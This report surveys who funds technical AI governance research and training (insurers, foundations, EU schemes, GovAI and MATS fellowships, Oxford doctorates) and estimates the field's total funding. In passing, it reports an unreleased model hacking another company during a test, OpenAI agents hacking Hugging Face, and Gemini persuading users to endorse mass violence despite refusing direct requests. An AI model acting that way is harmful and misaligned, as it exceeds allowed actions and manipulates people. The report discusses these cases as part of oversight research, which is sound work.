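Schmidt warned applicants that it was unlikely to fund a new benchmark without a credible argument that the benchmark was valid. Other funders should do the same, because a weak benchmark can reassure officials about a dangerous model.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on emerging technologies, is interested in who would pay for such tests over the long term. Its *Coordination and accountability* gives two examples from the summer of 2026 to explain the institute's concern. An unreleased model hacked another company during a test, and nobody was required to report it. The US Commerce Department put export controls on two models with little notice. Foresight hopes insurers can provide a layer between self-governance by companies and sudden intervention by governments.

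An insurer has its own reasons to demand a good audit. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of an accident that costs $500 million. The insurer must charge at least $10 million a year to break even. If better security halves the chance, the developer could save $5 million a year. The incentive is much weaker for the worst accidents, because no insurer could pay for them:

expected payout = chance of an accident × the damage or the insurer's limit, whichever is smaller

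If an insurance policy has a limit of $10 billion, the insurer pays no more for a $10 trillion catastrophe than for a $10 billion accident, so the premium reflects only a thousandth of the catastrophe's harm. Foresight invited ideas for dealing with this, including catastrophe bonds, shared funds among developers and liability for near misses, which could make a company pay extra for a small accident that might easily have become a disaster.

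Foresight also asked for ways to give assessors the information they need without leaking a developer's secrets, which is technical AI governance even though Foresight didn't call it that. The sums were small for such a hard problem. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lists a typical range of $30,000 to $100,000, with smaller amounts for projects on insurance and governance. Applicants who would work in person at Foresight's hubs in San Francisco or Berlin had priority.

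In an earlier programme, the Foresight Institute planned to give about $5 million a year across four areas of AI safety. Its security call, *Security Technologies for AI-Relevant Systems*, included privacy-enhancing cryptography, a field that includes zero-knowledge proofs. Foresight later changed the programme's focus and warned that it would fund only a few exceptional projects in that round.

### $8,000 a month for a mathematician

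Theoretical work can make good progress on a small grant. The researcher at Sorbonne Université who is studying how to prove how much computing a training run used asked for about $8,000 a month, including $6,000 in salary. Over four to 12 months, that would total roughly $32,000 to $96,000. Manifund approved a grant, but its size is unclear. The money supports one person who designs and checks protocols, while a separate team builds prototypes.

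The project could be useful even if it fails. The researcher expects at least to map how much computing each level of security requires, and might prove that some kinds of protocol are impossible, so that treaty designers would know not to depend on them. Manifund also published an AI-generated assessment of the proposal, which questioned whether the proofs could ever require little enough computing for use on the largest models and recommended more concrete milestones.

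Gavin Leech recommended the grant through grantmaking.ai, a new site that lists AI safety projects and what they need. *Find funding fast*, a forum post about the site, reports that its founders want a faster and more public process because a few large funds distribute most AI safety money privately and small projects get the least attention. The site's three initial reviewers already made grants through Manifund. Grantmaking.ai helps researchers whose projects would be too small for Coefficient Giving's governance team, although the Sorbonne applicant had already received about $60,000 from another Coefficient Giving programme for other work.

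### Funders who start from present harms

The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from foundations, wants to stop technology companies from controlling the direction of AI. In its *Strategy 2026-2030*, the fund promises to help technology experts and social justice groups win accountability and redirect AI towards "people, society and planet". The fund objects to the power that companies and governments already exercise through AI, whereas Astralis is mostly concerned about the power they could gain from much stronger systems.

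The European AI & Society Fund's *How ready are social and tech justice organisations* points out that the EU's AI Act lets companies judge how risky their own products are, and argues that the law will work only if someone enforces it robustly. The fund therefore created a €4 million programme called Making Regulation Work. It has given €400,000 to ten organisations working on how the Act takes effect, and €2 million to 15 projects that try to hold people accountable for misusing AI.

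The accountability grants attracted 325 proposals, and fewer than 5% were funded. Social justice organisations submitted 74% of the proposals, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026). The subjects of the funded proposals included workers' rights, environmental damage from data centres and the profiling of Black and migrant communities.

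At least two of the 15 projects are technical. The European AI & Society Fund's *15 new grantees to hold governments, employers and tech companies accountable* reports that AI Forensics, a nonprofit that audits the algorithms of large platforms, received €160,000. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin received €199,978 for an audit framework that combines computational methods with existing law and theories of justice, according to the ADAPT Centre's *AI Accountability Lab Awarded €199,978 Grant to Advance Justice-Oriented AI Auditing* (2025). Both projects fit Reuel and colleagues' definition of technical AI governance, but neither would clearly have fit Coefficient Giving's governance call.

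The two approaches need different evidence. If a city uses software to choose which families to investigate for benefit fraud, an auditor can compare how often it wrongly selects migrant and non-migrant families, and a family can take the result to court. Victims can testify to the harm, but the audit comes too late to protect them. Someone testing whether a model could help terrorists make a virus has no victims to point to and must argue from a test score to a possible disaster. The developer can dispute every step, but a convincing argument could prevent deaths.

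American foundations have a similar fund, Humanity AI, whose ten partners include Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* says that people want more control over AI in their lives, and that the communities closest to its effects often have the clearest idea of a fairer future. The fund gave $8 million to 12 organisations for work such as policy research, journalism and civil rights advocacy, and committed another $10 million to an open call. These first grants fund few technical tools.

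The two groups overlap. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation supports both Humanity AI and the companies' AI Safety Fund. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*, Algorithm Audit used the fund's general support to hire full-time staff and lead work on a Dutch technical standard. Algorithm Audit is also a partner in the EU AI Office's contract on sociotechnical risks.

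Both groups care about manipulation by AI because it harms people now and could become much more dangerous. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, granted $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for manipulation tests that will help the AI Office. The EU had budgeted €1.2 million for its contract on manipulation, so these grants add substantially to public spending on enforcement in this area.

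These combined efforts are still small beside the largest grants on catastrophic risk. European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports €10 million raised in 18 months, while Coefficient Giving committed $68 million to Epoch AI alone. Closer cooperation would make sense, because auditors of welfare software and auditors of biological risks both must overcome companies' claims that their systems are secret.

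### Cash, credits and access

Cash is the most useful help for most researchers because it pays salaries. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group that promotes secure enclaves, gave university researchers two cash grants in July. One funds a search for leaks in the kind of enclave an auditor might use to test a language model.

Researchers at Durham University will study whether timing and power measurements might reveal an auditor's questions to a cloud operator who cannot read them. A language model can store the intermediate results for text it has already processed, then reuse them to reply sooner when a new question begins with the same words. If users share these stored results, the operator could submit a guess and then watch whether the auditor's next question gets an unusually quick reply. The other award, at Indiana University, is for a system that can prove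 which data and rules went into making a dataset, a problem close to proving what a developer used to train a model.

In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits for free use of Tinker, its service for retraining models. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests research on how dangerous an open model could become after its release. A researcher could retrain the model on harmful tasks and measure how quickly it improved. A skill that appeared almost at once was probably already present but had not shown up before, while one that took a long time to appear was probably missing. Regulators need to tell these cases apart, and ordinary tests often fail to do so.

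Researchers cannot pay rent with credits, which also encourage them to study whatever the donor sells. Thinking Machines also releases its own open models, so it would benefit from evidence that they are safe. The research is no less useful for this, since the company also wants to know about the worst case, but someone without a stake in open models should replicate any reassuring result.

Access to models is often the hardest thing for researchers to get, and money does not always buy it. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* reports that outside evaluators already face significant limits on their access. Schmidt Sciences offers its grantees credits for the leading companies' models, so they do not have to ask each company separately. But credits normally buy only the access any customer can have, so they do not help auditors who need to see inside a model or test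 it before release. The AI Safety Fund's rule about deployed models left the same gap, so a grantee could not have used the fund's money to study the unreleased model that hacked another company.

### Can researchers stay independent of company money?

Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) points out that tobacco companies' money distorted health research and argues that technology companies' funding creates a similar conflict of interest in AI ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla estimated that 58% of AI ethics faculty at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies, according to *Big Tech Companies Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology* (2022).

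That figure measures exposure to company money and does not show that anyone changed a result. Funding can also influence which projects researchers propose, without anyone planning it or censoring anything. A professor who knows that companies prefer to fund tests of chatbots may propose one instead of a way to check whether companies are telling regulators the truth.

Company funding may also have benefits. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a 2005 study in which academics with industry money published more and said they could study newer and more interesting questions. Companies may choose to fund productive academics, so the money did not necessarily cause the difference. The paper also cites criticism that company influence at a leading conference on fairness and accountability led to conflicts of interest in peer review.

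The AI Safety Fund started with several safeguards. Meridian administered it separately from the companies, and the advisory committee included independent experts and people from AI companies. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy, and under the December 2024 call, criticising the funders would not disqualify them. The fund also required researchers to plan for peer feedback and encouraged them to release their work openly.

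The fund lost its most visible safeguard when Meridian closed and the companies' own forum took over. The forum may run the fund fairly, and it describes its selection of the 11 projects as rigorous, but outsiders now have to trust an organisation whose members make the products under study. The companies could restore much of that trust by handing the remaining money to a university or an established foundation.

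No study appears to have tested whether these safeguards work, but one case is mildly encouraging. FAR.AI, one of the 11 grantees, found that Gemini, a model made by Google, one of the fund's donors, would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused the same request when users made it directly. Founders Pledge reports that Google then built its own manipulation tests and reduced Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Depending on whether the finding or the grant came first, the fund either supported an organisation that had already embarrassed a donor or did not stop a grantee from doing so. But Google could fix the problem without losing much business, so the case is weak evidence that the safeguards would protect research that might delay a product or support a costly law.

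Freedom to publish also doesn't change who chooses the research questions. In 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm, ARIA, Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, issued a call for research on networks of AI agents. The foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offers up to $1 million per project and lists a Google DeepMind paper as one of its three inspirations. Schmidt Sciences manages the call. Projects must address problems that commercial interests are unlikely to solve, which is a sensible use of charitable money. The call excludes research that mainly advocates a specific policy, so a researcher could use the money to build a monitor for AI agents but would need another funder to argue for a law requiring one.

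A committee made up of the Confidential Computing Consortium's director and employees of TikTok, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta chooses all the projects the consortium funds. The consortium gives each university an unrestricted gift and expects the researchers to publish. The committee chose the Durham project even though it might expose a weakness in products that consortium members sell. Companies have good reason to want such flaws found, because customers will not pay for an enclave that leaks data, but they have less reason to fund a tool that could prove they broke a rule.

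Public-interest funders avoid this problem by refusing to depend on companies. In *Reclaiming AI for people, society and planet*, the European AI & Society Fund says it wants support for its field to be "free from the grip of corporate ties". Hewlett is willing to work with technology companies on shared security goals as long as civil society keeps its independence. But foundations have views of their own, and a fund that wants to weaken technology companies may be slow to support an audit likely to clear one. An audit would be most convincing if funders who disagree paid for it together and all accepted its method before anyone saw the result.

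## Who pays for academic posts and training?

A team that designs a location check for AI chips has to know how a chip stores its secret key, how an attacker might extract it, and what evidence a customs officer would accept. Few degrees teach all of this. Training that combines AI research with governance has been "chronically underdeveloped", according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Technical AI Governance Programme*. Oxford sells such training, so it has an interest in the claim, but employers describe a similar gap. In late 2025 the training programme MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, who reported that many technically strong candidates did not know which government agencies existed or how officials made policy.

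Project grants usually go to people who can already do the work, so some funders also pay people while they learn.

Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* is a funding call, with no closing date, for courses, fellowships, events and other ways of bringing people into the field. The funder had already paid for several alignment training programmes and suggested that other subjects, such as compute governance and information security for advanced models, might be "relatively neglected". It would consider, for instance, a summer fellowship in which people with technical backgrounds worked on both AI research and policy, or an online course to train software engineers as security specialists. It expects to make most decisions within three months.

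The call is adjacent to technical AI governance and mostly excludes research. A professor could get money for a summer school on chip security but probably not for a chip security laboratory. Coefficient Giving preferred to fund governance research through its governance call, which has since closed.

### Doctorates at Oxford

In December 2024 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in its *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter* that governments, companies and philanthropists seemed to be under-investing in technical AI governance training, and that it expected to fund seven doctoral students a year. Three months later Open Philanthropy gave the initiative a four-year grant of about £4.25 million, which Good Ventures says will support postgraduates, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. The first seven students arrived in autumn 2025.

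If seven more start each year, Oxford will have 7, 14, 21 and then 28 students during the grant:

money per student per year = £4,251,555 ÷ (7 + 14 + 21 + 28) ≈ £61,000

That has to cover the postdocs and visitors too, and overseas students' fees could use up a good part of it. A student who starts a four-year studentship in October 2026 will also finish in 2030, about a year after the grant ends, so Oxford has to hold some of the money back or find another funder.

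Each student has one supervisor in engineering or computer science and another in governance, policy or law, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Why TAIG?*. Because people with expertise in both subjects are scarce, this spares Oxford from having to find one professor who knows both. Students also get their own computing budget.

One of the 2026 studentships is joint with AIMS, an Oxford doctoral centre for autonomous systems whose name includes that of Britain's engineering research council. AIMS CDT's *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship* offers full fees and a living allowance for a project that builds on the catalogue by Reuel and colleagues. Its suggested problems include verifying the computation in a training run and letting outside auditors examine a system privately. How the partners share the cost is not public.

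Oxford also hires people with doctorates in other subjects. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) introduces two new postdocs, one specialising in random networks and the other in quantum information. It also reports 80 submissions to the group's workshop on technical AI governance at a leading machine learning conference in 2025.

University pay may make it hard to keep such people. TSG Lab's *Vacancies* lists a two-year Oxford post in AI and risk at £49,119 to £58,265 a year. According to Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), MATS offers experienced researchers $155,000 to $285,000 a year for residencies of 6 to 24 months. The top of Oxford's range is about half the bottom of MATS's.

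The university has also started a laboratory where chip designers and governance researchers work together. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab*, they plan to turn ideas for verifying AI systems into hardware designs, then early prototypes, and expect to release the first design in late 2026. The laboratory's affiliates include James Petrie, who helped design the flexHEG, and Naci Cankaya, who led the proposal to monitor a data centre's cables. The laboratory's funder is not public.

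### From a three-month fellowship to a new organisation

GovAI runs the largest governance-focused fellowship. Fellows spend three months on a research project of their choice, with a supervisor and seminars. Those starting in January 2027 will receive £12,000 in London (GovAI, *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*) or $21,000 in Washington (GovAI, *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*). GovAI can sponsor visas for London but not for Washington.

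GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 81 fellows and 18,000 applications in 2025, or about one fellow for every 220 applications. The director's introduction gives 74 fellows instead. GovAI also employed 15 Research Scholars, who stay for a year and can spend part of it working inside a government department. Technical governance was one of the scholars' subjects, but GovAI does not report how many scholars or fellows chose it.

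GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, on research as well as training. Coefficient Giving, SFF and Longview contributed, and they also support MATS, so the two best-known programmes would both struggle if these donors stopped funding training.

In July 2026 GovAI advertised a post for people who want to start an organisation. *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) offers a salary for 12 months, typically £70,000 to £113,500 in London or $80,000 to $180,000 in Washington, and about $150,000 from partner funders to test the idea. GovAI takes no stake in any resulting organisation and accepts that some people will reasonably decide not to start one.

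Several of its suggestions fall within technical AI governance, including an independent auditor of what AI companies can see and keep when customers use their models, and a group that would use AI and public data to trace illicit purchasing networks and spot treaty violations. The seed money is a third of SFF's average recommendation for AI hardware, so it would pay for interviews, a small trial and perhaps a contractor, but probably not for a tamper-resistant enclosure.

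### Learning to verify hardware at MATS

MATS fellows work for 12 weeks in a "stream" led by one or more mentors. In the winter 2027 round, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Each fellow on a technical track can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing.

The co-founders of Lucid Computing, Kristian Rönn and Greg Kollmer, mentor one MATS stream. Their company builds data-centre systems that produce cryptographic evidence of where and how an AI workload ran. MATS's *Lucid Computing* suggests projects on proving which model ran on which hardware, attacking secure enclaves, proving a chip's location, and working out which export rules such evidence would make enforceable.

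A fellow could combine several of these in a single project on location checks:

1. Choose a claim to prove, such as that a chip is in Norway.
2. Measure how precisely signal delays can establish it on a real, congested network.
3. Try to defeat the check with physical access to the machine.
4. Decide whether the evidence that survives would be enough for an export control official to act on.

An engineer might stop after the third step, and a policy researcher would struggle to reach it. The stream is therefore close to the mixed fellowship Coefficient Giving had imagined.

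Twelve weeks is very little time for the attack alone, and much of the value may come afterwards. According to MATS, over 80% of fellows get a further 6 to 12 months, with $7,680 a month to live on and $8,000 for computing. A second limitation is that Lucid sells the kind of system its fellows would attack, so an outsider should repeat any test that finds no flaws.

Other programmes train people who may go on to work in the field, although few specialise in it:

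| Programme | Length | Pay | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI fellowship | 3 months | £12,000 or $21,000 in total | 81 in 2025 |
| MATS fellowship | 12 weeks, often extended | $6,400 a month | About 120 offers in summer 2026 |
| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months | $155,000 to $285,000 a year | Up to 30 a year |
| LASR Labs, London | 13 weeks | £15,000 in total | Not established |
| ERA, Cambridge | 10 weeks | Stipend, amount not established | Not established |
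| Astra, Berkeley | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Not established |
| Oxford studentships | 4 years on the AIMS route | Fees and living allowance | 7 in 2025 |

### Where did the fellows go?

About 60% of GovAI's former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. Most of the others are studying, hold temporary posts or work in other fields, including AI safety. MATS, which counts a broader category of work, reports that about 80% of its 446 fellows over four years work in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded an AI safety start-up.

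Neither organisation separates out technical AI governance. One clear success is Cankaya, who now works on verification at MIRI and, in a testimonial published by MATS, credits the programme with improving their research experience and professional network. ERA also publishes testimonials from 12 of its more than 200 fellows, but these come from satisfied volunteers and reveal little about the other fellows. Oxford's first seven doctoral students will not finish for several years.

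Surveys suffer from the same problem in a milder form. In 2024 MATS heard from 72 former fellows, 46% of those it asked, and 78% of them were doing alignment research. The true share depends on the 85 or so who did not reply:

lowest possible share = 56 ÷ 157 ≈ 36%

highest possible share = (56 + 85) ÷ 157 ≈ 90%

Only 49% of those who replied had a job or internship in alignment. Another 29% were working independently, perhaps by choice or because nobody had hired them.

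MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* covers people whose last cohort was between the fifth and the ninth. In the fifth, sixth and seventh cohorts, 146 of 199 people (73%) had since published at least one paper. The figure for the ninth was 14%, but those fellows had had only about six months to publish.

### Would they have succeeded anyway?

Fellowships choose people who were already likely to do well. Mauricio Baker, one of Oxford's first seven students, had led RAND's study of how to verify international agreements. One senior fellow in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* is a former British diplomat who had built neural networks at NASA and had just completed a GovAI fellowship. It is therefore hard to tell from either career how much the latest programme added.

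An unsigned analysis of selection data from MATS (2026) examined how well application information, such as education, test scores and reviewers' ratings, predicts success. In three cohorts, this information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. A commercial coding test predicted who would get in, but its scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings.

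The same sort of information predicted publication somewhat better. Given one fellow who later published and one who did not, a statistical model would rank the first higher 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures are probably too high because the analyst tested the model on the same small groups used to build it.

Selection may still matter considerably. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and MATS made about 120 offers, so everyone in the cohort had already passed a highly selective process. Small differences among fellows may predict little even if, without any training, the average fellow would have done far better than the average applicant.

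A fairer test would compare fellows who only just got in with applicants who only just missed out. MATS put about 63 applicants on its waiting list in summer 2026. Suppose that two years later, 80% of 60 borderline fellows worked in the field, compared with 55% of 60 people who never got off the list. The programme would seem to have raised the share working in the field by 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. Following several cohorts would narrow that margin considerably. The comparison would take little more than a few emails and some searching of public profiles, and donors who pay millions for these programmes could reasonably insist on it.

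MATS reports that of 123 former fellows who answered a 2025 survey, 32 credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional contacts and 21 with a mentor's reference. Respondents could give several answers, and satisfied people were more likely to reply. The difference between skills and CVs matters to a funder because better skills can help a fellow do more work, while a better CV may only get them a job that another good applicant would have had.

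### More trainees than mentors

That risk is greater if jobs are scarce, and the 23 interviews by MATS suggest that junior jobs are scarce. Technical organisations reported having too few senior people to supervise newcomers, even when they had the money to hire. They therefore looked for researchers who could work almost alone from the first day, and trusted recommendations from people they knew more than credentials, interviews or even publications. This finding is more believable because MATS raises money to train junior researchers and so had little reason to want it. MATS held fewer interviews about governance, and the results there are less certain.

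A simple model shows why more fellowships might not help:

junior jobs that open each year = senior researchers × juniors each can supervise ÷ years each junior needs supervision

In a hypothetical example, 30 senior researchers each supervise three juniors for three years, so 30 junior jobs open each year. If fellowships train 150 people a year, 120 of them have to look for work elsewhere. Doubling the fellowships would raise that number to 270, because it would not add any jobs.

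AI may make the shortage of junior jobs worse. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior technical staff and more people with good judgement about what to research. Experienced engineers could already tell when an AI had written bad code, while beginners often accepted it. A doctoral student who starts in 2026 has time to develop that judgement, but a three-month fellow mostly does not.

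GovAI says the field has too few organisations for the important work to be done, and more money for ambitious projects than ever before. It also reports growing demand for managers, communicators and operations staff, and opened a fellowship track for them in 2026. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* mentions projects proposed by the AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Oxford's AI governance group. Muehlhauser, at Coefficient Giving, likewise wanted dozens of projects for which no good applications had arrived.

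Both accounts are probably right, because they concern different people. A funder looking for someone to found a verification company cannot use a talented graduate who needs two years of supervision, and an organisation whose only chip specialist is overworked cannot take on three more graduates. Extra money is therefore better spent producing more people who can lead. Residencies and GovAI's entrepreneur post do this directly. Funders could also pay experienced chip and security engineers to spend a year learning policy, and pay to free mentors from some of their other duties.

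Longer placements would also help employers. Some told MATS that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who did well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but leave little time for research. Longer placements make more sense for hardware verification, where building and attacking a device can easily take a year.

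## How much money has gone to the field?

Funders put roughly $40 million to $150 million into technical AI governance research between 2024 and late 2026. This estimate is based on individual sums that are public, because no funder or database publishes a total. About half of the higher figure is for data on AI trends, which many people would not count as part of the field.

The estimate covers money for outside researchers and organisations, but not for government staff who do similar work. The latest £120 million for Britain's AI Security Institute is more than even the high figure. The estimate also excludes adjacent programmes that publish too little detail to separate the relevant part, which could be a large omission. For example, counting a quarter of ARIA's Scaling Trust budget would add about $16 million.

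### Dedicated calls

All the money in a dedicated call counts toward the field's total. SFF recommended $4.1 million in its 2024 hardware round. Longview Philanthropy expected to award $2 million to $10 million in 2025, but no awards are public. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Longview directed $60 million to AI safety that year, so it could have afforded the top of that range, but it may have found few proposals it liked.

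The EU's three schemes had a combined budget of €17.6 million, or about $20.2 million at $1.15 to the euro. The recipients and amounts are both known for only about $10.1 million of that. This consists of a €7 million research call, for which the EU chose two projects, and a contract led by FAR.AI with a budget of €1.8 million.

Dedicated calls total roughly $16 million to $34 million. More than half of this is European public money for enforcing the AI Act, and the rest is private money for hardware.

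### Grants for technical projects

The estimate includes $680,000 to Daniel Kang for work on benchmarks, from Coefficient Giving's governance call. It also includes $615,000 that Open Philanthropy lists for zero-knowledge audits, which probably came through the same call. The estimate leaves out the inclusive schemes in India and Singapore because the amounts awarded to their winners are not public.

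Grants made outside any call for proposals are much larger. Good Ventures records $10.9 million for OpenMined's work on secure enclaves, and its *University of Oxford* (2025) records $5.4 million for the university's technical AI governance programme. Jaan Tallinn's $500,000 for flexHEG prototypes at Saturn Data brings the total to $16.9 million. The date of the OpenMined grant is uncertain and may fall just before 2024.

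Several smaller grants are harder to classify. They paid for tests of AI hacking, standards for AI developers, work on chip export controls, and manipulation tests for the EU. Counting all of them would add $1.4 million to the total.

### How classification changes the total

General support is harder to count. The $11.5 million that Good Ventures records for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in 2025 could pay for technical or non-technical work. The amount that counts is $2.9 million if a quarter of the work is technical and $8.6 million if three quarters is, a difference larger than SFF's entire hardware round.

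Applying the same two fractions to all of IAPS's grants since January 2024 and to GovAI's $3 million in general support gives a range of $4.6 million to $13.8 million. Both fractions are guesses, which the two institutes could replace by publishing the share of staff time they spend on technical work.

Some project grants also combine technical AI governance with other work. Longterm Wiki's *ERA* describes a grant of about $2.3 million for two fellowship programmes and a conference on technical AI governance, with no separate budget for the conference. The estimate excludes this grant because the conference probably took only a small part of it.

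The largest uncertainty comes from funding for Epoch AI, whose data on AI trends count as ecosystem monitoring. Coefficient Giving's $68 million renewal of Epoch's funding is about twice the highest plausible total for all the dedicated calls. Adding Epoch's 2025 grant and funding for similar research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology brings this category to $75.7 million.

Epoch's funding is better shown separately. There is a good case for counting some of it, since rules based on training compute depend on data like Epoch's. But companies and journalists use Epoch's work too, and counting all of the funding would make the field look well funded even if almost nobody were paying for verification or audits.

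Safety grants can include some governance work too. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for work on controlling AI systems that might not share their developers' goals. Redwood's chief scientist also helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Investigating incidents is useful to regulators, so a generous estimate could include a small part of Redwood's money, though the table leaves it out.

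| Funding | Low, $ million | High, $ million | Assumption for low figure | Assumption for high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF hardware round | 4.1 | 4.1 | All recommended grants went ahead | Same |
| Longview hardware call | 2.0 | 10.0 | Longview spent the least it expected to | It spent the most |
| EU dedicated schemes | 10.1 | 20.2 | Only awards with a known winner and price count | The EU spent all three budgets |
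| Coefficient Giving's governance call | 1.3 | 1.3 | The two technical grants linked to the call count | Same |
| Other technical project grants | 16.9 | 18.3 | OpenMined, Oxford and Saturn Data count | The four smaller types of grant also count |
| General support for IAPS and GovAI | 4.6 | 13.8 | A quarter of their work is technical | Three quarters is technical |
| British systemic safety grants and European audits | 1.2 | 1.9 | Three British projects count, at the maximum grant | Six British projects count |
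| AI Safety Fund | 0 | 3.2 | Its safety research does not count | Seven of its 11 grants count, at the average size |
| Data on AI trends | 0 | 75.7 | Epoch and similar research do not count | All of it counts |
| **Total** | **40.2** | **148.5** | | |

Without the data on AI trends, the high total would be $72.8 million. The actual amount could be higher, because some funders keep their grants private.

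### Promises, payments and double counting

A recommended grant may never reach its recipient, as SFF warned in its hardware round. In its much larger 2026 round, SFF cut the recommended total from $64.6 million to $63.1 million within about two weeks and withdrew one recommendation after the recipient had received an early payment, according to Manifund.

Even less certain is a prize of $5 million to $20 million that SFF has offered for starting inspections between leading AI laboratories, which would cover security risks before a laboratory deploys a model. Tallinn promised $5 million outright and up to $5 million more, adding one dollar for every two from other donors, so the prize can reach $20 million only if others contribute $10 million. It would be a major addition to the field, but it does not belong in the total until someone wins it.

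Grants that last several years cause a different error. The table counts each grant in full when the funder announces it, although the recipient may spend it much later. If Epoch's renewal started in September 2026 and Epoch spends it evenly, then:

spending by the end of 2026 = $68 million × 4 months ÷ 36 months ≈ $7.6 million

Counting only that part would reduce the high total from $148.5 million to about $88 million. Sometimes the funding period is also unknown. The German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years, or between about €7 million and €17 million a year, for a new AI safety fund whose subjects include verification.

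Adding up funders' own lists may also count the same money twice. The Future of Life Institute's $1 million for the hardware round appears in both its own grant records and SFF's, so the table uses only SFF's total. Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has since passed on more than $9 million in small grants to individuals and projects. Manifund thinks such overlaps do not much change the overall picture for AI safety, but counting $1 million twice matters more in a field as small as technical AI governance.

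Unpublished grants, by contrast, make estimates of the total too low. As of November 2026, Coefficient Giving's public database did not include its $160 million grant to Resolution or its grant to Redwood. It had announced both elsewhere, but it could easily have made smaller governance grants without announcing them. Longview says one of its funds supported 18 organisations in nine months, but does not publish how much that fund gave.

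The estimate includes only cash because the worth of gifts in kind is uncertain. In October 2026, for example, Nvidia promised British researchers computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia makes the chips, so the computing probably costs it less than a customer would pay, and a laboratory cannot use it to hire anyone.

Revisions and exchange rates matter less. Open Philanthropy first recorded IAPS's January 2024 grant as $2,916,898, and Good Ventures now lists it as $3,011,895, about 3% more. The funder converted the Oxford grant from pounds at about $1.28 to the pound, but used $1.25 for the fellowship and conference grant. At the second rate, the Oxford grant would be worth about $112,000 less. If a euro were worth $1.05 instead of $1.15, the EU's three budgets would total $1.8 million less. Neither exchange-rate change would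 affect the conclusion.

### Estimates for AI safety as a whole

Manifund's estimates for individual AI safety funders add up to about $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Manifund used public grant lists where it could, and otherwise relied on job advertisements, private messages and its own guesses. The totals leave out governments and several smaller funders.

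The 2026 figure is partly a forecast because it includes $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to help society cope with AI, but it had not published a list of them by November. By late September, it had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes, about four times the nearly $200 million it had paid out.

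Estimates disagree even for the best-known funder. There are three figures for what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025:

| 2025 total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $324 million | Published grants from its fund for transformative AI |
| $351 million | Its own figure for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| $409 million | Published grants from the transformative AI fund and a second fund for global catastrophic risks |

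Manifund uses the highest figure. The second fund also covers areas other than AI, so that figure may include some unrelated work, but it excludes unpublished grants. Coefficient Giving's figure may also leave out some or all of the $140 million that its governance team directed. If it leaves out the full amount, the total is about $491 million.

Manifund also launched a database called Trace in August 2026. *Announcing Trace* reported $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,500 grants going back to 2003. By 1 November the total had risen to $3.5 billion and the number of funders from over 700 to over 800, so at least some of the increase probably came from finding more records rather than from new giving.

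Trace is useful for looking up a particular organisation but less reliable for totals. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the grants' subject labels and may have made mistakes. Trace's figures for funders that do not report their giving are rough guesses. It estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes quick grants for urgent projects, gave $25 million in 2026, while Manifund's bulletin puts the figure at $40 million.

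Sorting grants by hand can be more careful than labelling them automatically, but it still requires judgement. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigned each of 89 organisations to one or two subjects based on its website, and put about 86% of the money under AI. By that classification, Manifund's figure would be about $5 million too high, because it counts SFF's whole 2025 total as AI safety.

The largest disagreement is about government funding. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 analysis of the field's growth, finds that it overtook philanthropy around 2023. If so, a total that excludes governments would omit more than half the money. Philanthropy may have become the larger source again in 2026, as Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion.

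According to the same analysis, investors have put about $268 million into AI safety start-ups. The money can pay for useful tools, including ones for auditors, but investors expect a return. A start-up that sells monitoring software to AI companies can attract investment more easily than a group that designs inspections for a treaty no state has signed. Adding investments to grants would make such unprofitable work look better funded than it is.

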